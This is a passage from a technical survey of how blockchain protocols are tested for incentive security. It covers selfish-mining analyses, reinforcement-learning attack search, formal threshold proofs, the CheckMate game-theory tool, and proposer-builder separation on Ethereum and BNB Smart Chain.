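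### When extending a block costs almost nothing

A Bitcoin miner has to divide its computing power to extend several blocks at once. Under proof of stake, or proof of space, in which participants commit disk space instead of coins, each attempt takes almost no computing power. An attacker can therefore build private branches from many blocks at the same time, which greatly increases the number of possible strategies.

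Chatterjee, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains*, analyse this case for longest-chain protocols that draw each block's lottery from the previous block. Their attacker builds up to f private branches on each of the last d public blocks. If it has a fraction p of the resources and tries to extend σ blocks at once, it finds the next block with probability

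σp ÷ (1 − p + σp).

With p = 0.3 and σ = 1, this is 30%. With σ = 4, it is 63%, although many of the extra blocks are on old branches and never become useful.

The analysis uses the same guess-and-test method for shares as Sapirshtein and colleagues, and an existing program solves each MDP with guaranteed precision. The output is a strategy and the share it earns, which can be as close to the best share in the model as the evaluator wants. Because an attacker could carry out the strategy in practice, this share is a lower bound on what the best attack earns.

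With p = 0.3 and two branches on each of four public blocks, the attacker gets at least half of all accepted blocks, at least 20 percentage points more than it would by following the protocol. It also gets more than it would from a version of selfish mining that grows a private tree from a single block, whatever the tie-breaking share.

The cost of the calculation rises quickly. The following figures use branches of at most four blocks, and the times are for a computer with 16 GB of memory:

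| Public blocks attacked (d) | Branches on each (f) | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 150 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 3,750 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2 | 187,500 | 38 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 9,375,000 | 21.6 hours |

The attacker's share was still rising significantly when Chatterjee and colleagues' calculations became too slow to extend, so the best attack probably earns more. They left out branches longer than four blocks and private branches that themselves fork. They consider leaving out forking private branches minor, because several simple branches beat one private tree. But they did not test trees on several blocks at once, which might do better than either.

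The model also caps the number of blocks the attacker tries to extend. This is realistic for proof of space and time, which the Chia network uses, because each attempt requires a slow calculation that more computers can't speed up. It's less realistic for pure proof of stake or proof of space, where attempts take almost no computation and participants can predict when they will be able to extend their own blocks. Earlier research found that an attacker who extends every block can multiply its effective resources by up to 2.72, so such chains are secure only if the attacker has less than 26.9% of the resources. An attacker with 30% could then threaten the whole chain, and an estimate that it would win half the blocks is too low.

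Chatterjee and colleagues provide no upper limit on the best attack, so their method can show that a design is unsafe, but a low result doesn't show that it's safe. The next section covers the different kind of argument needed for an upper limit.

### Learning attacks by trial and error

MDP solvers fail if there are too many states. They also fail if several attackers adapt to each other, because the chance of each outcome then changes as the rivals change their strategies. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses deep reinforcement learning for these cases. A neural network replaces the table of best actions for each state, and it improves by playing the game many times.

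An evaluator uses SquirRL in three stages:

1. Build a simulator of the protocol. Choose the actions and the information the network receives, such as the length of each branch, the rewards at stake and the moves now possible.
2. Choose the number of attackers and their resources.
3. Choose a learning algorithm and a reward. The program plays simulated games and adjusts the network towards the choices that earned more.

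SquirRL was first tested on known attacks. With one attacker and γ = 0.5, it learned to follow the protocol below 25% of the hash power, and above that it came within 1% of the optimal selfish mining income. With two mining pools that can secretly send members to sabotage each other, it learned the equilibrium that Eyal had calculated, with strategies and incomes within 0.01 of his values.

The method also handled hash shares that change over time. Hou and colleagues trained it on random fluctuations, then tested it on a month of 2019 data from four currencies, with an attacker who began with 40% of the hash power. On the Bitcoin data, the learned strategy earned 58.5% of the blocks, and Sapirshtein and colleagues' strategy earned 56.6%. The difference is within the statistical error, so the test shows only that the learned strategy did about as well.

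#### Several attackers

In the first experiments with two attackers, an attacker could earn less than an honest miner of the same size even if it followed the protocol. This happened because the simulator let attackers act only after seeing the honest miner's move. Security researchers normally assume this order to give attackers an advantage, but with two attackers it prevented either of them from behaving exactly like an honest miner. Hou and colleagues changed the simulator so that every block was followed by four turns. The honest miner published in the first turn, and the attackers had time to respond before the next block.

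In the corrected simulator, a learning attacker earned more against an optimal selfish miner than a second optimal selfish miner did. It is therefore not an equilibrium for two miners to both use the strategy that is best against honest miners. With three learning attackers, none earned more than it would have by following the protocol, and all three settled on doing so. When one began forcing more ties, it lost income and soon stopped. Hou and colleagues say this is consistent with the absence of selfish mining on Bitcoin but doesn't prove that following the protocol is an equilibrium.

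*Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* reaches a more worrying conclusion about a miner whose rival uses Eyal and Sirer's basic strategy. In the model, this miner can't see the rival's hidden blocks and acts on what it can observe. It still has a much lower profitability threshold than a basic selfish miner, and it earns almost as much as if it could see everything. The two results are compatible because the rival here never changes its strategy, while SquirRL's attackers all adapt. An evaluator should test both fixed and adaptive rivals, since some miners may be slow to react.

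#### A new attack on a combined protocol

SquirRL also found a previously unknown attack on a simplified version of Casper, in the form Ethereum was then planning to add to proof of work. Validators were to vote on checkpoints in a chain that miners still produced. Earlier researchers had proved that honest voting was an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes, but they had left mining out of the game. An attacker who both mines and votes can do the following:

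1. It mines in secret until it has two hidden checkpoints, one after the other.
2. When the other miners publish a rival checkpoint, it publishes its first one, which starts a competing vote.
3. It waits until the rival checkpoint has almost a third of the votes and then publishes its second one, which makes its own branch longer.
4. The remaining validators vote for the attacker's branch, as the rules require. The protocol penalises those who voted for the rival.

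The attack raised the attacker's share of voting rewards by up to 30%. It could also drive honest validators out, as a discouragement attack does. Ethereum dropped this design before it ran on the main chain and later moved entirely to proof of stake.

#### Why finding no attack proves nothing

If a learning program finds a profitable strategy, the evaluator can replay it in the simulator and measure the income. If it finds none, the protocol may be sound, but the program may also have stopped learning too early, lacked an action that an attack needs, or received too little information about the state.

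In the experiments with several attackers, the learning algorithm did poorly in the corrected simulator with its standard settings, because an attacker had to plan over many more turns before it benefited from its choices. Hou and colleagues trained the algorithm for about two million games and introduced the extra turns gradually. They also started games from positions that selfish miners had created and temporarily rewarded the attackers for withholding blocks. An evaluator who had kept the standard settings could have reported that no attack existed.

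Testing the program on known attacks reduces this risk, but only for games similar to those it has already solved. No one had calculated the best strategies for three competing selfish miners, so Hou and colleagues had no known answer to check their result against, which was that none of the three miners profits.

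## Prove that no deviation pays

A search can miss a profitable deviation, but a proof can cover every strategy in a model, including strategies nobody has thought of and branches too long for a computer to list. The proof doesn't apply outside that model. For example, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proof that no strategy beats following the protocol holds only while the difficulty stays fixed.

### The largest miner that gains nothing

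For Bitcoin, the threshold is the hash share below which following the protocol is an equilibrium. Researchers establish a lower bound on it by proving that no deviation is profitable below some share, and an upper bound by finding a deviation that is profitable above some share.

In *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016), Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds of 0.308 and 0.455 on the share of mining power above which deviating pays. Their model gave miners few actions and assumed that a deviating miner loses every tie. The upper bound is loose, because Eyal and Sirer's strategy already pays above one third under the same assumption about ties. Sapirshtein and colleagues used an MDP to put the threshold near 32.9%, but that result depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

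*Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, 2026) confines the threshold to an interval narrower than 0.001, whatever the tie-breaking shares are.

#### What the miner may do

Their model has two tie-breaking shares instead of one:

- **γ⁺** applies when the public chain catches up with a branch the miner was already hiding.
- **γ⁻** applies when the miner was behind and catches up with the public chain.

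In the first case, the miner has its block ready and can release it as soon as a rival's block appears. In the second, the rival's block has usually reached everyone already, so γ⁻ should be close to zero if miners extend the block they saw first.

The miner can hide blocks, publish any of them at any time, mine on older blocks or stop mining. It can also use part of its computing power to deviate and the rest to follow the protocol. Its payoff is its number of accepted blocks divided by the growth of the public chain.

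An evaluator should also report the model's limits with the result. The model assumes that messages arrive instantly, all blocks are worth the same, and hash shares stay fixed. It also doesn't let the miner start a fork from further back than the last point where its own blocks meet the public chain.

#### One miner against everyone else

An equilibrium concerns one deviator at a time, so the proof assumes that one miner, with hash share α, can do anything the model allows while everyone else follows the protocol. The others all behave alike, so the proof can treat them as a single miner with share 1 − α.

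Next, the proof uses a score like the one in Sapirshtein and colleagues' search, with the miner's fair share α as the share the miner must exceed. The miner gains 1 point for each of its blocks that the network permanently accepts and loses α points each time the public chain grows by one block.

The proof then assigns a number V to every position in the game, such as "two hidden blocks against one public block". V is a credit that has to cover whatever the miner might still gain from that position. It is zero at the start and never negative. For every position and every possible action, it must satisfy

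V(now) ≥ expected change in score + expected V(next position).

If this holds everywhere, the expected score plus the expected credit can never rise above zero, its starting value. The credit is never negative, so the expected score can't be positive. No strategy, even one that depends on everything that has happened so far, can then earn the miner more than its fair share.

#### Checking the first hidden block

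For example, suppose the miner loses every tie and has just found a block. Publishing it earns 1 point minus a charge of α, so V must be at least 1 − α at this position. The condition at the start of the game rules out any higher value, so V is exactly 1 − α.

Hiding the block must therefore be worth no more than 1 − α. If the miner gives up whenever it falls behind, hiding is worth

α(1 − α)(2 − 3α) ÷ (1 − 2α).

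| Hash share α | Value of publishing | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

At a share of 0.35, no V can satisfy the conditions, because hiding a block is worth more than the credit allows. The break-even point of one third matches Eyal and Sirer's. The real threshold is slightly lower because the miner can sometimes gain by continuing when it is behind, and the full proof also covers those positions.

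#### Finding the certificate

There are infinitely many positions, so nobody can choose V for each one separately. Sakurai and colleagues use separate unknowns for positions where the branches have up to 20 blocks, and simple formulas with a few unknown coefficients for longer branches. Every condition on V is then a linear inequality in the unknowns, so linear programming, a standard method for such systems, can look for values that satisfy all of them.

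If the search finds such values, they are a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic. Sakurai and colleagues calculate with exact fractions, so a rounding error can't produce a false proof. They also prove that a certificate for one hash share yields a certificate for every smaller share, so it is enough to search for the largest share that has one.

The linear program covers only eight kinds of action, such as waiting, overriding the public chain and forcing a tie. Two further arguments extend the result to everything else in the model:

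1. For any other action, one of the eight does at least as well. For example, publishing blocks from a branch that is already too short to win has no effect on the other miners, so the miner loses nothing by keeping them hidden.
2. Splitting computing power doesn't help. The part that follows the protocol can collect only its proportional share of the blocks that the deviating part doesn't win.

#### Strategies that set the upper bound

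If the linear program finds no certificate, a profitable deviation may exist, or the formulas for V may be too simple. Sakurai and colleagues therefore calculate the upper bound separately, from three kinds of strategy:

- Eyal and Sirer's original strategy.
- A variant in which the miner hides its first block and keeps mining on its branch after falling one block behind. It gives up when it is two behind, unless the branches have already reached a set length.
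- A strategy in which the miner publishes its first block at once if it finds one before the others do. If the others find one first, it ignores their block and tries to replace it.

The threshold can't be higher than the lowest share at which one of these strategies becomes profitable. For a miner that loses every tie, the second strategy breaks even at about 32.9%, the same figure Sapirshtein and colleagues found by computer.

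The third strategy shows why the model needs two tie-breaking shares. If half of the other miners would side with a miner that catches up from behind (γ⁻ = 0.5), the formula gives a break-even point of about 28.5% of the computing power, even if γ⁺ is zero. An evaluator who measured only γ⁺ would conclude that the break-even point is about a third.

#### From a million cases to all of them

Sakurai and colleagues ran both calculations for a million pairs of γ⁻ and γ⁺, varying each from 0 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001. The lower and upper bounds never differed by more than 0.00000025.

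To cover values between grid points, they prove that the threshold never rises as either tie-breaking share increases. For example, if γ⁻ is 0.2504 and γ⁺ is 0.1007, the threshold is at least the lower bound for (0.251, 0.101) and at most the upper bound for (0.250, 0.100). This interval is never wider than 0.000998. Almost all of that width comes from the grid spacing, so a finer grid would narrow it.

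The result also extends to accidental forks, if they cost the other miners a fraction s of their blocks and the deviating miner none. With α* as the original threshold, the new one is

(1 − s)α* ÷ (1 − sα*).

If 1% of the other miners' blocks are lost, a threshold of 32.9% falls to 32.7%. If 10% are lost, it falls to 30.6%.

#### Where the guarantee stops

A miner with 30% of the computing power who loses every tie can't gain by deviating in this model. The same miner might gain on the real network, because this model leaves out the fees and windfalls that lowered the threshold for profitable deviation to about 26% in Bahrani and colleagues' model. This model also leaves out withholding inside a mining pool and assumes everyone else follows the protocol, so it doesn't cover a miner whose rivals are already withholding blocks.

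The proof is still useful for testing a new design despite these gaps. A designer who changes the tie-breaking rule can look up the new threshold without running another search, but one who changes the value of a block needs a new proof.

### Let a solver check the whole game

Proof-of-stake protocols and payment channels often consist of short exchanges in which each participant has a few choices. An evaluator can write such an exchange as a finite tree. *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that automatically proves or disproves the security of such trees.

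At each branching point, one player chooses an action. Each endpoint lists a payoff for every player. The payoffs can contain symbols instead of numbers, so one proof can cover every possible deposit, fee or account balance. The evaluator marks one path through the tree as the prescribed behaviour and adds any assumptions, such as "the fee is positive". CheckMate then tests three properties:

- **Weak immunity:** a player who follows the protocol never ends with a negative payoff, whatever the others do.
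- **Collusion resilience:** the players who follow the protocol can respond to any smaller group's deviation so that the group's total payoff doesn't rise above what it gets on the prescribed path.
- **Practicality:** the prescribed path is what happens if each player, at every point in the tree, picks the action that is best for itself from there on.

Game theorists call the third property a subgame perfect equilibrium. It is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because it rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

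*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a company deciding whether to enter a market. The prescribed path is to stay out. If it enters, the established company can share the profits or start a price war that hurts both. Staying out is collusion resilient because the established company could respond to entry with a price war, but it is not practical because, once the newcomer has entered, the established company earns more by sharing.

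#### A proposer and a rival's vote

Suppose a proposer can include a rival's vote in its block, as the protocol prescribes, or leave it out. Compared with including it, a proposer that leaves the vote out gains g from outside the protocol and pays a penalty p, while the rival loses m.

| Proposer's choice | Proposer's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Include the vote | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it out | g − p | −m |

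The game is practical if 0 ≥ g − p, that is, if p ≥ g. It is collusion resilient under the same condition, because each possible deviating group contains only one player, and the rival has no choice to make.

The game is weak immune only if −m ≥ 0, which fails for any loss m above zero, however large the penalty is. With g = 3, p = 4 and m = 7, a proposer who cares only about income includes the vote, but one who wants to hurt the rival can omit it, losing 1 coin to make the rival lose 7. The griefing ratio is m ÷ (p − g) = 7.

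Collusion resilience also needs its own condition once there is a third player. Suppose a competitor of the rival gains k when the vote is missing, perhaps because the rival's customers switch to the competitor. The proposer and the competitor together gain g − p + k, so the game is collusion resilient only if p ≥ g + k. With k = 2, the penalty of 4 makes the game practical, but the two players can still gain 1 coin by colluding and sharing the proceeds.

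The result also depends on which payoff the evaluator sets to zero. If it is the payoff of someone who isn't taking part, an Ethereum sync-committee signer gets 7 units when the proposer includes its signature and −7 when the proposer doesn't, so the game isn't weak immune. Without the penalty, the signer would get 0 instead of −7, and the game would be weak immune. If the evaluator instead sets the payoff for following the protocol to zero, as in the table, the game isn't weak immune even without the penalty.

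#### How the solver reaches an answer

CheckMate represents each action in the tree as a true-or-false variable and requires exactly one action to be true at each branching point. It fixes the actions on the prescribed path and adds a condition for each relevant endpoint. For weak immunity, the condition is that if a player's choices can lead to the endpoint, that player's payoff there is at least zero. A general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic then looks for a choice of actions that meets these conditions for all permitted values of the symbols.

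When the right choice depends on which amounts are larger, CheckMate splits the problem into cases, such as p ≥ g and p < g, and checks each one. Brugger and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete, so it gives the correct answer for every tree it finishes checking.

If a property fails, the solver finds a set of conflicting requirements, and CheckMate uses them to construct an attack. In the vote game, its output would show that leaving out the vote harms the rival.

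CheckMate can also calculate the weakest extra assumption that would make the property hold. For practicality in the vote game, that assumption is p ≥ g, which a designer can use to set the penalty. For weak immunity, no such assumption exists if m is positive, so adjusting the amounts in the proposer's payoff won't help and the designer has to change the rules.

### What CheckMate has tested

Brugger and colleagues applied CheckMate to the Lightning payment network. Two users who share a Lightning channel can close it together, or one can close it alone and wait for a time limit to pass. In a simplified version of the game, neither path has all three properties:

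- Closing together isn't weak immune. One user can ask to close, and the other can ignore the request and leave the funds locked.
- Closing alone isn't practical. The user who closes alone could avoid the wait by asking the other to cooperate.

The full model of the closing game has only 221 branching points and endpoints, but about 16 trillion combinations of strategies. In that model, closing together passes all three tests, but closing alone still isn't practical. The simplified game made the protocol look less safe than it is, probably because it left out what a user can do after being ignored.

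CheckMate also found the collusion that Avarikioti and colleagues describe, in which two users on a Lightning payment's route bypass an intermediary between them. In a simplified game with three intermediaries who each charge a fee f, the colluding pair earn 3f minus a small cost for waiting, instead of 2f. The bypassed intermediary has its money locked up and earns no fee.

Brugger and colleagues added weaker immunity, a looser form of weak immunity, because of losses from waiting like these. It ignores losses too small to matter, such as the inconvenience of having money temporarily locked up.

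*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster rewrite of CheckMate and its results on 15 games. Five of these modeled blockchain protocols, and the others were an auction, two versions of tic-tac-toe and seven standard problems from game theory. The largest blockchain game had five players and 36,113 nodes (branching points and endpoints).

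Some of the results were directly usable. For one of the game theory problems, the tool calculated that the prescribed path would be practical if 2d + f ≥ p, where d, f and p are amounts in that game's payoffs. For the auction, it found that the auctioneer and one bidder could collude to make sure that bidder won, and that no assumption about the amounts would make the auction secure. The tool did not finish the larger tic-tac-toe game within an hour.

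#### Splitting the game into parts

Bocevska and colleagues made the tool faster in 2025 by analysing parts of the tree separately and combining the results. A yes or no for each part isn't enough to decide the whole game. In the market game, the part after the newcomer enters isn't weak immune, because a price war would leave the newcomer with a loss. The whole game is still weak immune, because a newcomer who follows the prescribed path never enters.

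CheckMate therefore records which players each part protects. To decide whether a player is safe at a branching point, it uses these rules:

1. At an endpoint, the player is safe if its payoff isn't negative.
2. Where someone else chooses, the player is safe only if it is safe after every possible action.
3. Where the player chooses on the prescribed path, it must be safe after the prescribed action.
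4. Where the player chooses anywhere else, it needs only one safe action.

These rules give the earlier answer for the vote game. The proposer makes the only choice, so the rival is safe only if it is safe after both actions, and it isn't safe when the proposer leaves out the vote.

For collusion resilience, CheckMate records which groups of players each part of the game tree is safe against. For practicality, it records the payoffs that self-interested players could reach in each part. Bocevska and colleagues prove that combining these records gives the same answer as analysing the whole tree at once.

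The larger tic-tac-toe game has 549,946 nodes. The new version checked its weak immunity in about 5 seconds, instead of the old version's 255. It checked practicality in 37 seconds, while the old version had not finished after eight hours. On a Lightning routing game with three players, the new version found every counterexample to practicality in just under 5 minutes instead of 51. Splitting the problem into cases isn't always faster. Checking whether it is practical to close a Lightning channel together took 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3, because the tool created too many cases.

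The largest test was a Lightning routing game with four players and a game tree of 144,342,306 nodes. The complete tree would not fit in 200 gigabytes of storage, so the researchers generated 1,440 large parts of it one at a time, analysed each and kept only the results. This left a tree of 1,836 nodes. The routing game was weaker immune, but it was not weak immune, collusion resilient or practical.

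#### What doesn't fit into a tree

CheckMate requires a game that ends after a limited number of moves and in which every player knows all earlier moves. Selfish mining breaks both conditions, because it can continue indefinitely and depends on blocks that the other miners can't see. CheckMate also can't represent chance, so it can't express a miner's probability of finding the next block. It suits a single duty or transaction, such as including a vote or closing a channel, while a method like that of Sakurai and colleagues suits mining better.

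CheckMate also checks only the game the evaluator writes. Brugger and colleagues describe turning a real protocol into a game tree as intricate and time-consuming. The researchers use scripts to generate the largest models, which are too big to write by hand, but someone still has to decide which actions and payoffs to include. Bocevska and colleagues leave for future work building the tree automatically from a protocol's definition or code, and including outside events such as price changes.

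Second-order effects are especially easy to leave out of a tree. In a discouragement attack, for example, a proposer omits votes but gains from this only after rivals have left. If the evaluator sets g to the proposer's immediate gain, the attack may still be profitable even if the tool correctly proves that p ≥ g. The evaluator has to work out the later gain separately and add it to g.

### Checking safety is a different task

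Other tools check whether a consensus protocol works as its designers intended. IsabeLLM and Agora, both from 2026, use language models to help check the safety of consensus protocols or their code. Such tools can catch mistakes that an incentive analysis would miss, such as a bug that makes two nodes disagree about which blocks are valid.

A safety proof doesn't show whether participants would earn more by deviating from the protocol, whether a penalty exceeds the gain from the behavior it is meant to deter, or how little it costs one participant to harm another. A protocol that rewards selfish mining can pass a safety check or a code review, because the other nodes still run correct software and agree on one chain.

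## Change the rules and test the change

A repair changes what participants earn, so it may reward conduct that the old rule did not. Slashing for missed slots and rewards that shrink with delay, for example, each need their own tests. An evaluator has to test a repair against the attack it is meant to stop, then search for deviations that only the repaired protocol allows.

### Breaking ties differently

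Eyal and Sirer proposed the smallest fix for selfish mining. When two branches are equally long, miners pick one at random instead of extending the one they saw first. This sets γ to 1/2 for every attacker, and the formula then gives a threshold of 1/4.

Random tie-breaking hurts well-connected selfish pools and helps badly connected ones. A selfish pool with 30% of the computing power gets 38.1% of the accepted blocks if it wins every tie, 27.3% if it loses every tie and 32.7% if ties are random. The change therefore makes withholding blocks profitable for a pool of this size that would otherwise lose every tie. Sapirshtein and colleagues also found that the best strategy against random tie-breaking is profitable from about 23.2% of the computing power, slightly below the intended 25%.

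Heilman's Freshness Preferred rule (2014) is meant to make withheld blocks lose ties. Each block contains a recent timestamp from a trusted source, which nobody can predict or forge. If two competing blocks arrive within two minutes of each other, miners choose the one with the more recent timestamp. A withheld block usually has the older timestamp, so the threshold for profitable selfish mining rises to about 32%. The rule does nothing against a pool whose branch is already longer, and it makes the chain depend on the source of the timestamps.

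The rule also gives miners of any size a way to gain by deviating. When a rival publishes a block, a miner can ignore it for two minutes and try to mine a replacement. If the miner succeeds, the replacement is fresher and the other miners switch to it. If someone extends the rival's block first, the miner returns to the main chain and loses nothing, much as in the Uncle Maker attack. With exact timestamps and ten-minute blocks, a miner with 10% of the mining power could replace about 1.8% of the others' blocks and raise its share to nearly 10.2%.

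*Publish or Perish*, which Ren Zhang and Bart Preneel proposed in 2017, compares branches by weight when their lengths are close. Blocks that arrive late add no weight, and a block gains weight by linking to a competitor of its parent. If a pool releases a hidden block as soon as a rival appears, other miners can link to it, so the block adds weight to both branches. If the pool waits longer, the block adds weight to neither.

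Nodes still switch to any branch that is at least k blocks longer, because otherwise two halves of the network could stay on different branches forever after an outage. A small k lets an attacker win by building a short lead in secret, but a large k makes splits last longer, whether they are accidental or caused by an attacker interrupting connections. Inertial mining has the same trade-off.

### Paying for work that loses the race

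Under proof of work, Ethereum paid the miner of an orphaned block, which it called an uncle, 7/8 of the normal reward if the next block referred to it, and less if a later one did. These payments compensated the victims of a selfish miner, but they also reduced the selfish miner's losses when its own blocks were orphaned.

The pool with 30% of the power that loses every tie finds 30 of every 100 blocks and loses 8.5 of them. Without uncle rewards it earns 21.5 block rewards. With them it also gets 7/8 of the value of the lost blocks, for a total of 28.9. The chain gains only 78.8 blocks, so if the difficulty rule ignores uncles, the pool eventually earns 36.7 rewards per 100 accepted blocks, compared with 30 for honest mining. If the rule counts every orphaned block, the pool earns 28.9, less than it would by mining honestly. Uncle rewards are therefore safe only with a difficulty rule that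 counts orphaned blocks, which Ethereum approximated in 2017.

FruitChains moves transactions and most of the rewards into "fruits", which are easier to mine than blocks. Miners search for both with the same hash, and blocks collect the fruits. A fruit stays valid as long as it refers to a recent enough block, so if a selfish miner orphans a rival's block, another miner can still include its fruits later.

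StrongChain counts "weak headers", which are solutions that miss the full target but still prove some work. Each one adds weight to its branch and earns its miner a small reward. Honest miners' weak headers accumulate on the public branch, so a selfish pool needs more than an equal number of blocks to overtake it, and exact ties become rare.

Both designs have weaknesses of their own. In FruitChains, two fruits can contain the same transactions, so the protocol needs a rule for who gets the fees. In StrongChain, a block producer chooses which weak headers to include. Suppose a block pays 1 coin, a weak header pays 0.1, and miners find ten weak headers per block. If a miner with 20% of the power leaves its rivals' weak headers out of its own blocks, its share of new coins rises from 20% to 21.7%, because its rivals together lose 0.8 coins each time. The miner doesn't receive more coins, and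 its lighter blocks are more likely to lose a fork.

#### The comparison with several attackers

In *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026), Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues simulated Bitcoin's protocol (Nakamoto consensus), StrongChain and FruitChains under the same conditions. In each round, the simulator picked a miner at random, weighted by mining power, and that miner produced a block, fruit or weak header. The attackers worked independently and followed Eyal and Sirer's strategy, adapted to each protocol. The researchers ran each setting five times for 100,000 rounds, without fees or accidental forks.

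The table gives the smallest hash share at which each attacker earns at least its fair share, when all attackers are the same size:

| Attackers | Tie-breaking share γ | Nakamoto | StrongChain | FruitChains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 46% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | not reported | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | not reported | 38% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 14% | 17% | 17% |
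| 7 | 0.5 | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Both repairs do better than Bitcoin's rule in every row, and the attacker's connections hardly matter under FruitChains. Perešíni and colleagues call StrongChain the most resistant, but in their results it leads only against a single attacker, and FruitChains is ahead against two or three. Both repairs lose nearly all their advantage with seven attackers, partly because seven equal attackers can't hold more than 14.3% of the mining power each. At 13% each, they control 91% of it, leaving only 9% with miners who follow the protocol.

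A more serious limit is that the attackers use a strategy designed for Bitcoin. A strategy designed for the repaired protocol might be profitable at a lower share, so these thresholds are upper limits. There is evidence of this for FruitChains. Zhang and Preneel, cited by Perešíni and colleagues, computed the best strategy for an attacker that loses every tie and found that it earned more under FruitChains than under Bitcoin's rule. One likely reason is that the attacker's fruits also survive when it loses a race, so it risks less by withholding.

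### Selling the right to fill a block

Ethereum's largest repair, proposer-builder separation, addresses MEV. Finding MEV takes fast connections, trading software and private deals with traders. If a large staking company could make 0.10 ether from a block and a home validator only 0.04, the company would grow faster and small validators would have a reason to join it. Proposer-builder separation lets the validator keep the right to propose a block and auction off the job of filling it. Specialist builders compete for that job, so the home validator should receive a bid close to 0.10 ether.

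The two sides can't simply trade, because a proposer who sees the block could copy its profitable trades, and a builder who goes first could fail to deliver. Ethereum's current system, MEV-Boost, uses relays that both sides trust:

1. Traders called searchers find opportunities and send bundles of transactions to builders.
2. Builders assemble complete blocks and send them to relays with a bid.
3. A relay checks each block and shows the proposer only the header and the highest bid.
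4. The proposer signs the header without seeing the transactions.
5. The relay publishes the full block.

A proposer that signs a second block for the same slot can be slashed, but no similar penalty protects the proposer from a relay that hides bids or fails to publish.

The separation spread MEV income among validators. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks used it by December 2025. But the concentration moved to the builders. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of the market, but by September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7%. BuilderNet later took over Beaverbuild's share, and the market remained about as concentrated.

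Zhang and colleagues examined all of Ethereum's transactions over two years, from September 2023. They identified 75 sources of transactions that worked mainly with particular builders and supplied about 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. A new builder needs such deals to win blocks, but sources prefer builders that already win often. While the two leading builders were becoming dominant, income from exclusive deals rose and fell with their market shares, but it did not afterwards. The researchers conclude that separating block building from block proposing leads to concentration, because large builders have increasing advantages and better information, and newcomers face high barriers. The evidence for concentration is stronger than the evidence for its cause, because there is no version of Ethereum without the separation to compare.

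Relays are concentrated too. The five largest accounted for about 90% of block production in October 2026, according to *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

#### The same result without relays

BNB Smart Chain, a network with about 40 active validators, adopted a version without relays in 2024. Only approved builders may take part, and they send their bids directly to the next proposer. The proposer signs a receipt for the best bid and then receives the transactions. If the builder doesn't deliver them, the proposer blacklists it and takes the next bid.

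*MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the results from April 2025 to February 2026. Two companies, 48Club (46.6%) and Blockrazor (41.3%), produced nearly 88% of the blocks made by builders. The paper also found that from late May 2025 the leading builders were running large-scale arbitrage themselves, which independent searchers had mostly done before.

Removing relays did not prevent concentration on BNB Smart Chain. The comparison can't isolate the effect of relays, though, because the chain also restricts who can build blocks and produces them much faster. The study gives a block time of three seconds, but the block numbers it lists imply about 0.8 seconds, which gives outside traders even less time to compete.

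#### Transactions that builders leave out

A proposer who signs a header without seeing the block can't add a transaction that the builder omitted. This became important in August 2022, when the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from. Some relays and builders stopped handling its transactions. A builder that omits a transaction loses only the fee, which can be much less than the legal risk of including it.

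Wahrstätter and colleagues found that actors complying with the sanctions made 46% of the Ethereum blocks they studied. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study's finding that censored transactions were delayed by 85% on average.

Censorship of this kind only delays a transaction if some builder is still willing to include it. If builders with 87.7% of the blocks refused a transaction, the sender would wait about eight slots on average, or 98 seconds, instead of one slot. The study of BNB Smart Chain argues that the chain's design is more vulnerable than Ethereum's, but it measured arbitrage profits, not censored transactions.

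### Building the auction into the protocol

*EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing trust in relays with rules that validators enforce. Builders deposit at least 1 ether and send signed bids. The proposer puts the winning bid in its block, and the builder reveals the transactions later in the slot. A committee of 512 validators votes on whether the transactions and any blobs arrived on time.

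The protocol takes the payment from the builder's deposit. The proposer gets paid if the transactions join the chain, or if validators with at least 60% of the slot's stake voted for the proposer's block. With that many votes, a builder that wins and then fails to deliver still has to pay. A proposer can also build its own block.

This design is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which went live on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). It is not yet live on the main network, so developers can still change the rules before they apply to real money, though they also need to test each change.

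#### Winning the auction and then withholding the block

The built-in auction lets a builder decide whether to publish its block, a choice it doesn't have when a relay publishes the block. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a schedule that requires the builder to deliver its blobs within ten seconds of the start of the slot. Sending them takes about two seconds, so the builder has about eight seconds to watch prices before it decides.

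Suppose a builder's block contains a purchase of ether on a blockchain exchange, which the builder plans to resell on an ordinary one. If the price falls, the builder can hold back a blob so that the block's transactions never take effect. It owes its bid either way, so it compares only what the block is now worth with zero:

- If the block is worth more than zero, the builder reveals it.
- If completing the trades would lose money, the builder withholds it and the slot stays empty.

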